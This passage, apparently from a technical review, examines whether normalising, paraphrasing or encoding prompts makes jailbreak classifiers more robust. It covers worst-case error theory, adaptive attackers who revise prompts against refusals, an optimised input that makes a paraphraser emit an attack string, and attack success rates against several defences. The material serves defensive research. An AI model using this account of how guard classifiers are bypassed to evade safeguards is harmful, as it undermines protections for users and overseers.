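Comparing the raw and retrained versions answers the main question. The augmented, generated and direct versions are included because each uses outside knowledge differently. In a fair test, all three would use the same language model that does the paraphrasing. The researchers would repeat the comparison for normalisation, paraphrasing and reduction to intent, with at least two classifiers, such as logistic regression on embeddings and a fine-tuned guard model.

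Sensible sizes for the labelled set would be 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Thirty is the minimum that Sangfor's system needs for a new attack. At the small sizes, results depend heavily on which prompts are sampled, so each of those sizes would need perhaps 20 random samples. Annotators should label the original prompts, since a paraphrase can change the correct label. Any labels used to choose the transformation or tune the classifier should count towards the total.

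The classifier would train on some families of jailbreak attacks and be tested on others. The test should include disguises that the transformation can undo, such as digits for letters, and attacks it can't undo, such as role-play in ordinary English. The underlying requests should also differ between training and test, or the classifier could succeed by memorizing them. The harmless prompts need the same formats and disguises as the harmful ones, because Wang and colleagues found that probes can otherwise learn the format instead of the harm. For example, the harmless prompts should include chemistry questions in which students type "ir0n".

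The researchers would also need a separate set of attack families for choosing settings. Górski and colleagues tested three versions of their classifier on text similar to the training data and on the unfamiliar Polish prompts. From one version to the next, F1 rose very slightly on the similar text (0.911, 0.914 and 0.914) but fell on the unfamiliar prompts (0.699, 0.656 and 0.606). Choosing the version with the highest F1 on similar text would have selected the one that did worst on the unfamiliar prompts.

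The main result would be the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, with the threshold reset for each version. At 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts allows only ten false alarms, so 100,000 would be much better. Ordinary traffic can supply that many, but if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the sample would contain about as many real attacks as permitted false alarms, so annotators would have to check the highest-scoring prompts. The researchers should also report false alarms on harmless prompts that look suspicious, and log loss, which reflects score changes that don't cross the threshold.

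Each attack family needs a fairly large test set. If the raw classifier catches 80% of attacks, the retrained one catches 85%, and their results differ on 15%, then with 100 test prompts the standard error of the difference in catch rates is nearly 4 points, so the 5-point gain could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points.

If the theory applies to prompts, the retrained version should beat the raw version at some of the smaller training-set sizes, and its advantage should shrink or reverse by 10,000 labels. That advantage might be small at 30 labels and larger at 300, as in the Gaussian model. If the augmented version did just as well, a designer could get the same benefit without rewriting every user's prompt. If only the frozen version improved, and by about the same amount at every size, the transformation would be correcting a mismatch between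 training and test prompts, not making up for a shortage of labels.

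## What changes when attackers adapt to the transformation

The argument that transforming the input helps when labelled data are limited assumes that prompts at run time resemble the labelled ones. Attackers have a reason to write prompts that don't. They can send a prompt, see whether the system blocks it, and try a different one, so a transformation that works well against earlier attacks may do little against those written after it is deployed.

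### Worst-case error

Let B(x) be the allowed set, meaning all the variants of a prompt x that an attacker could send for the same purpose. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define what they call the robust classification error. It is the worst-case error, in which the attacker picks the variant:

R_wc(f) = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ].

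The classifier counts as correct on a prompt x only if it classifies every variant in B(x) correctly. Ordinary users don't try to get blocked, so for a harmless prompt B(x) can contain just the prompt as typed. If B(x) is also limited to the typed prompt for harmful prompts, the worst-case error equals the ordinary error.

The earlier argument about the Bayes error also applies to the worst case. Transforming a prompt and then classifying the result is itself a way to classify raw prompts, so the transformation cannot improve an ideal robust classifier.

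Randomised transformations need a slightly different argument, because fixing the random seed, as in the earlier proof, could help an attacker who would otherwise have to choose a variant before the draw. If p(x) is the probability that the randomised system flags x, we can instead replace the system with a fixed rule that flags x whenever p(x) is above some threshold t. When t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average worst-case error of these fixed rules equals the worst-case error of the randomised system. At least one rule does no worse than the average, so the best fixed rule is at least as good as the randomised system against an attacker with one try.

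A transformation can still make the attacker's choice of variant irrelevant. If T gives the same output for every variant in B(x), then g makes the same decision for all of them, and the system's worst-case error equals its ordinary error. A canonical form meets this condition when the allowed set B(x) lies within one orbit.

Adaptation can reverse the result of the two-cue example, in which normalisation raised the Bayes error from 17.8% to 20%. Suppose attackers can choose their spelling freely and switch to ordinary spelling once they learn that odd spelling makes a prompt more likely to be flagged. The rule that was ideal on raw prompts then misses every harmful prompt without the content cue and still flags harmless users with odd spelling, so its error rises to 20.8%. The normalised classifier stays at 20% because its decisions never depended on spelling. The loss is much larger for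 an operator who needs few false alarms and so flags only prompts with both cues, because that rule used to catch 24% of harmful prompts and would now catch none.

Adaptation also weakens part of the case against transformation, the objection that it removes evidence the classifier could use. If attackers can stop leaving that evidence without hurting their attacks, it is of little use in the long run, and a designer loses little by normalising it away.

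### Partial coverage

Most transformations neutralise only some of the variants an attacker could use. Suppose a transformation neutralises 90% of them and the remaining 10% get past the classifier. An attacker who picks a variant at random succeeds 10% of the time. With 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| Variants neutralised | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries |
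|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who knows which variants still get past the classifier needs only one try, so the worst-case success rate is 100% in every row except the last. Real tries are also not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, though some requests may be much harder to disguise than others.

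The same arithmetic applies to a randomised transformation, which may change a prompt differently each time. If the classifier blocks a particular prompt nine times out of ten, an attacker who sends it 20 times also has about an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. With a fixed transformation, the classifier would make the same decision every time. An operator can avoid this problem by averaging the classifier's scores over many random draws, which takes more computation.

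### Robust learning from few labels

When attackers adapt, new prompts no longer come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so Turgeman and Tirer's theorem no longer applies. A designer may also have too few labels for a harder task.

Schmidt and colleagues studied the harder task in the same kind of Gaussian model, with d dimensions. Each coordinate of a class mean has a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With this much noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a rule with an ordinary error of at most 1%. The researchers then let an attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. The number of examples n needed for a low worst-case error satisfies

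c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. Multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 therefore raises the requirement about tenfold, apart from the logarithm, while the ordinary task still needs one example.

When a learner estimates weights from n examples, each weight has a random error of about σ/√n. Thousands of these errors mostly cancel on an ordinary new point, but an attacker can make them add up by shifting each coordinate slightly in the direction its weight makes harmful. Keeping the total error small takes about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d at this level of noise.

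Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected worst-case error close to 50%, including algorithms that begin with a transformation chosen without knowledge of the class means. The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier, because the proof uses one shift per class that works against all algorithms trained on the same examples.

A second model in the paper gives the opposite result and is the best theoretical argument for transforming inputs under attack. In this model, every coordinate of a real data point is either +1 or −1, and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for the ordinary task, but linear classifiers need many more for the worst case. This changes if the designer first replaces every coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't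 change its sign, so this step restores the original point exactly. A classifier trained on a single example then has a worst-case error of at most 1%.

The benefit depends on how well the transformation matches the changes the attacker is allowed to make. If the attacker could change each number by more than 1, they could flip every sign, and rounding would offer no protection.

Schmidt and colleagues tested rounding on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. When they replaced the first layer of a neural network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer labelled images to resist small changes to the pixels. The original network could have learned to threshold the pixels itself, so this is further evidence that building in a transformation can reduce the number of labels needed. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, thresholding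 made no significant difference, as the theory predicts for data that aren't close to binary.

Later work found that many of the extra examples don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the worst-case error into an accuracy part and a stability part. A simple version of the split is

R_wc(f) ≤ P[ f(x) ≠ y ] + P[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x) ].

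The last term doesn't contain the label y, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled prompts. Zhai and colleagues show that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the Gaussian model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they report gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pinneri and Louizos used a similar idea in their consistency training of guard models, but it covered only the paraphrases that their language model generated.

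*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that extra training data can improve an adversarially robust model's accuracy on unaltered test data, reduce it, or make it fall and then recover.

### A text encoding with a known worst case

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea of a constant output to text. The attacker can make one small typo in every word but must leave the first and last letters in place. A four-word sentence then has hundreds of millions of variants, and an average film review has about 10⁹⁷.

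Their transformation sorts the 100,000 most common English words into clusters and replaces each word with the most common member of its cluster. It assigns each typo to the cluster of the most common word that could have produced it. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on the transformed training text rather than using a frozen classifier.

Clustering involves a trade-off between keeping the output the same despite typos and preserving the differences between words, which Jones and colleagues call stability and fidelity. Every typo gets the same output as the original word only if any two words that share a possible typo are in the same cluster. This links words in chains, so "at" and "about" end up together even though no single typo could come from both. Giving each word its own cluster would preserve all the differences between words but let typos change the output. One version of their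 encoding maximises stability, and the other balances the two goals.

The exact worst-case accuracy is easy to compute because the transformation usually reduces even 10⁹⁷ variants of a prompt to a handful of outputs. The researchers ran the classifier on each output and counted the prompt as correct only if every answer was right. They couldn't do this for the other systems in the table, so they ran a limited search for damaging typos. The figures from that search are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. All results are averages over six language-understanding tasks.

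| System | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy under search | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Learned typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Encoding with maximum stability | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced encoding | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The typo corrector preserves more meaning than the encoding when it guesses correctly, but it sometimes guesses wrong, and an attacker can find many of those cases with even a limited search. A paraphraser is more like the typo corrector than the encoding, because it works well on average but nobody can list its possible outputs. Data augmentation did even worse under attack, although it had performed about as well as canonical forms when no attacker was choosing the variants.

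The balanced encoding's main drawback is that it lowers accuracy on ordinary text by 10.1 points. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how many inputs come from attackers. If the table's figures carried over to prompts, the encoding would make fewer errors than plain BERT once about 13% of inputs came from attackers who search for the worst variant. If one prompt in a thousand came from such attackers, the encoding would be worthwhile only if the operator considered a missed attack about 150 times as bad as an error on an ordinary prompt, which is plausible for the most dangerous requests but not for mild rudeness.

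An encoding that covers a larger set of allowed changes doesn't always lose more accuracy. The loss depends on how many different words an attacker can make look the same. In a further test, the attacker could rearrange all the inner letters of a word. The encoding built for this attack had a worst-case accuracy of 81.4%, probably because few common words share the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so the clusters could be small.

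The guarantee covers only the changes in the allowed set. Jones and colleagues say that their method extends easily to synonyms, but that added sentences and rearranged grammar are harder to handle. Covering all paraphrases may be undesirable, because it would merge the earlier chain of questions about getting into a car into one, just as the encoding merges "at" and "about".

The experiments also used the full training sets, so they don't show how the encoding performs with 300 labels. Górski and colleagues later built a normaliser that handles a wider range of disguises, but they didn't test it against attackers who adapt.

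### Paraphrasing and retokenisation under attack

Jain and colleagues also tried to defeat their own paraphrasing and retokenisation defences for chat models. Paraphrasing had worked very well on Vicuna against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence. On Guanaco, it had reduced the success rate of such attacks from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for the same requests with no attack string. On Alpaca, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, but that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack string.

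They then assumed an attacker with full access to the paraphraser, which was Llama 2. An optimiser found an input that the paraphraser turned into the intended attack string, word for word. This single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a language model placed in front of another model can itself be attacked. They expected the attack to be considerably harder without access to the paraphraser or its instructions.

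Retokenisation was less effective against the original attack. Skipping 40% of the tokeniser's merges lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But it also made Vicuna slightly more willing to answer plain harmful requests (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because safety training had used only normal tokens. An attack designed to counter retokenisation did no better than the original on these two models. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because even without the defence, the new attack did little better on Vicuna than no attack.

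A later study suggests that both defences protect poorly against persistent attackers. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) ran five attack methods that keep revising a prompt in response to the defended system. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, averaged over the methods that could run on each model.

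| Defence | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Retokenisation | not possible | 75% | 83% |
| Trained rewriter, fixed | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Trained rewriter, updated during use | 28% | 35% | 32% |

Paraphrasing lowered attack success by only 4 to 6 points. The contrast with the earlier results is partly due to the attacks, most of which produce fluent text that survives paraphrasing. But one of the five is an improved version of the string-based attack that Jain and colleagues used, and paraphrasing reduced its success rate only from 84% to 80% on OLMo 2 and from 92% to 86% on Llama 3. The two studies used different models, but adaptation probably explains much of the gap.

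The last two rows of the table give results for a rewriter that Kaneko and colleagues trained for this purpose. They trained it first to recover the plain request from a disguised one, then to produce wording that makes the chat model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The updated version keeps training on prompts that the chat model refuses. The rewriter's training excluded the attack method under test, so the results show some ability to handle new attacks, although about three in ten attacks succeeded.

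This rewriter is not evidence that transforming the input saves labels, because the training sets contained 39,000 harmful and 84,000 harmless examples. Its designers also fitted it to the task, so it is better seen as part of the classifier. The gain from updating does suggest that a fixed transformation won't stay useful indefinitely. Updating also carries a risk, because the system treats every refused prompt as harmful, including any that the chat model refused by mistake.

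### Randomised transformations

Randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a study of image classifiers, points out that a random transformation T followed by a classifier f defines a fixed classifier,

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ],

where the average is over the random draws. An attacker or tester who averages only a few draws gets a noisy estimate of F and may miss a weakness that more draws would reveal. The paper reports that researchers typically used 10 to 30 draws, and argues that a fair test needs enough of them to approximate F accurately.

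*Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that earlier work on images found randomised defences effective against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but not against those with full knowledge. Jain and colleagues mention a preprocessing defence for images that nobody had broken by 2023, although two analyses from 2022 hinted that it was insecure and that attacking it simply took too much computation.

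A transformation can even make a classifier less robust to an attacker who knows about it. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed denoising networks in front of image classifiers that had already been trained to resist attack. When the attacker knew both parts, adding a denoiser often lowered accuracy because the denoiser had become the weak point. Attacked images were at an average distance of 7.5 from the originals before denoising and 18.7 after it, so the denoiser amplified the damage it was meant to remove. Training the denoiser on attacks against the whole system helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

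A hand-written normaliser is much less exposed to adaptive attacks than a paraphrasing model, because its rules are short enough for a designer to check. The demonstration with Llama 2 suggests that paraphrasing models are vulnerable to these attacks.

### Keeping only the informative words

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024), built a transformation that removes parts of a prompt instead of rewriting it. A small trained model scores each token, and the system replaces the less informative ones with full stops before the prompt reaches a chat model. The design follows a principle called the information bottleneck, which chooses the shortened prompt X_sub to minimise

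α I(X; X_sub) − I(Y; X_sub).

The first term penalises keeping information about the original prompt X, and the second rewards keeping information about the expected response Y, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the researchers minimise approximations to both. Like the trained rewriter, this transformation depends on labels, because training uses the expected responses.

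The researchers tested their system, IBProtector, on attacks prepared in advance and on attacks that could be revised for up to 20 rounds. Both tests used the same attack method, so the effect of adaptation is unusually clear. The table gives results for Vicuna-13B. Semantic Smooth is an earlier defence that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt in randomly chosen ways.

| Defence | Success of prepared attacks | Success of adapting attackers | Average rounds |
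|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 92% | 6.1 |
| Semantic Smooth | 20.0% | 86% | 8.4 |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 52% | 15.6 |

Random rewriting and IBProtector look equally good when tested only on prepared attacks. When attackers adapt, random rewriting provides almost no protection, while IBProtector stops nearly half the attempts. On Llama 2, which resists attacks better even without a defence, IBProtector lowered the adapting attackers' success rate from 52% to 36%.

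These figures come from 50 requests, so the 52% for Vicuna has a standard error of about 7 points. The attackers were also limited to 20 rounds. If every round had the same independent chance of success, the rate would rise from 52% after 20 rounds to about 97% after 100. The true rate after 100 rounds would probably be lower, because some requests are harder to disguise than others. The attackers also worked only by trial and error, without using knowledge of how the token-scoring model works.

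### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that a transformation doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. Jain and colleagues argue that computing power is the limit on a realistic attacker, so a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack requires. The attacks they studied already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers fully know the system behind a commercial chatbot, because developers keep the details secret. They note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from such secrecy.

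Keeping the transformation secret and increasing the computation an attack needs both make a difference, but the argument about computation is weaker than it was. The attack that Jain and colleagues tested had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. Two of the methods that Kaneko and colleagues ran need at most 20 and 40 prompts, respectively, because a second language model proposes the revisions. Jain and colleagues had warned that automated attacks on text might not stay weak.

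Making each attempt harder is more valuable if the operator also limits the number of attempts. In the coverage example, if the transformation neutralises 90% of variants, closing an account after five flagged prompts reduces the attacker's chance of success from 88% to 41%. If it neutralises 99%, the chance falls from 18% to 5%. This works only if attackers can't easily open new accounts and the classifier rarely flags honest users. The limit also does nothing against an attack that someone else has already found and published.

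### More context and internal activations

Anthropic described its next generation of classifiers in early 2026. The system gives its classifiers more input, and none of the stages Anthropic described rewrites the prompt.

The first generation used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and Anthropic found that attackers could exploit this by making each look harmless alone. The company replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. In tests by human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half but increased compute use by 50%. To reduce compute use, a lightweight classifier now screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because flagging an exchange triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The complete system adds about 1% to compute use.

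Checking the model's answer limits attackers in a way that cleaning up the prompt can't, because they can word a request however they like but still need an answer they can use. Disguising a request can also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

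The first stage adds little computation because it reads the chatbot's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. Anthropic claims that these are much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. The evidence is encouraging but comes from the company itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that such a probe was nearly as robust as separate fine-tuned classifiers when all of them refused 0.1% of ordinary prompts. People hired to attack the full system made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. When Anthropic published these results, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many requests.

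A developer who uses another company's model usually can't read its activations and may have to use a text-only classifier. If a developer can read the activations, a transformation may have little estimation error left to remove. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their data, with labels from a larger classifier, and found that more examples did not improve it.
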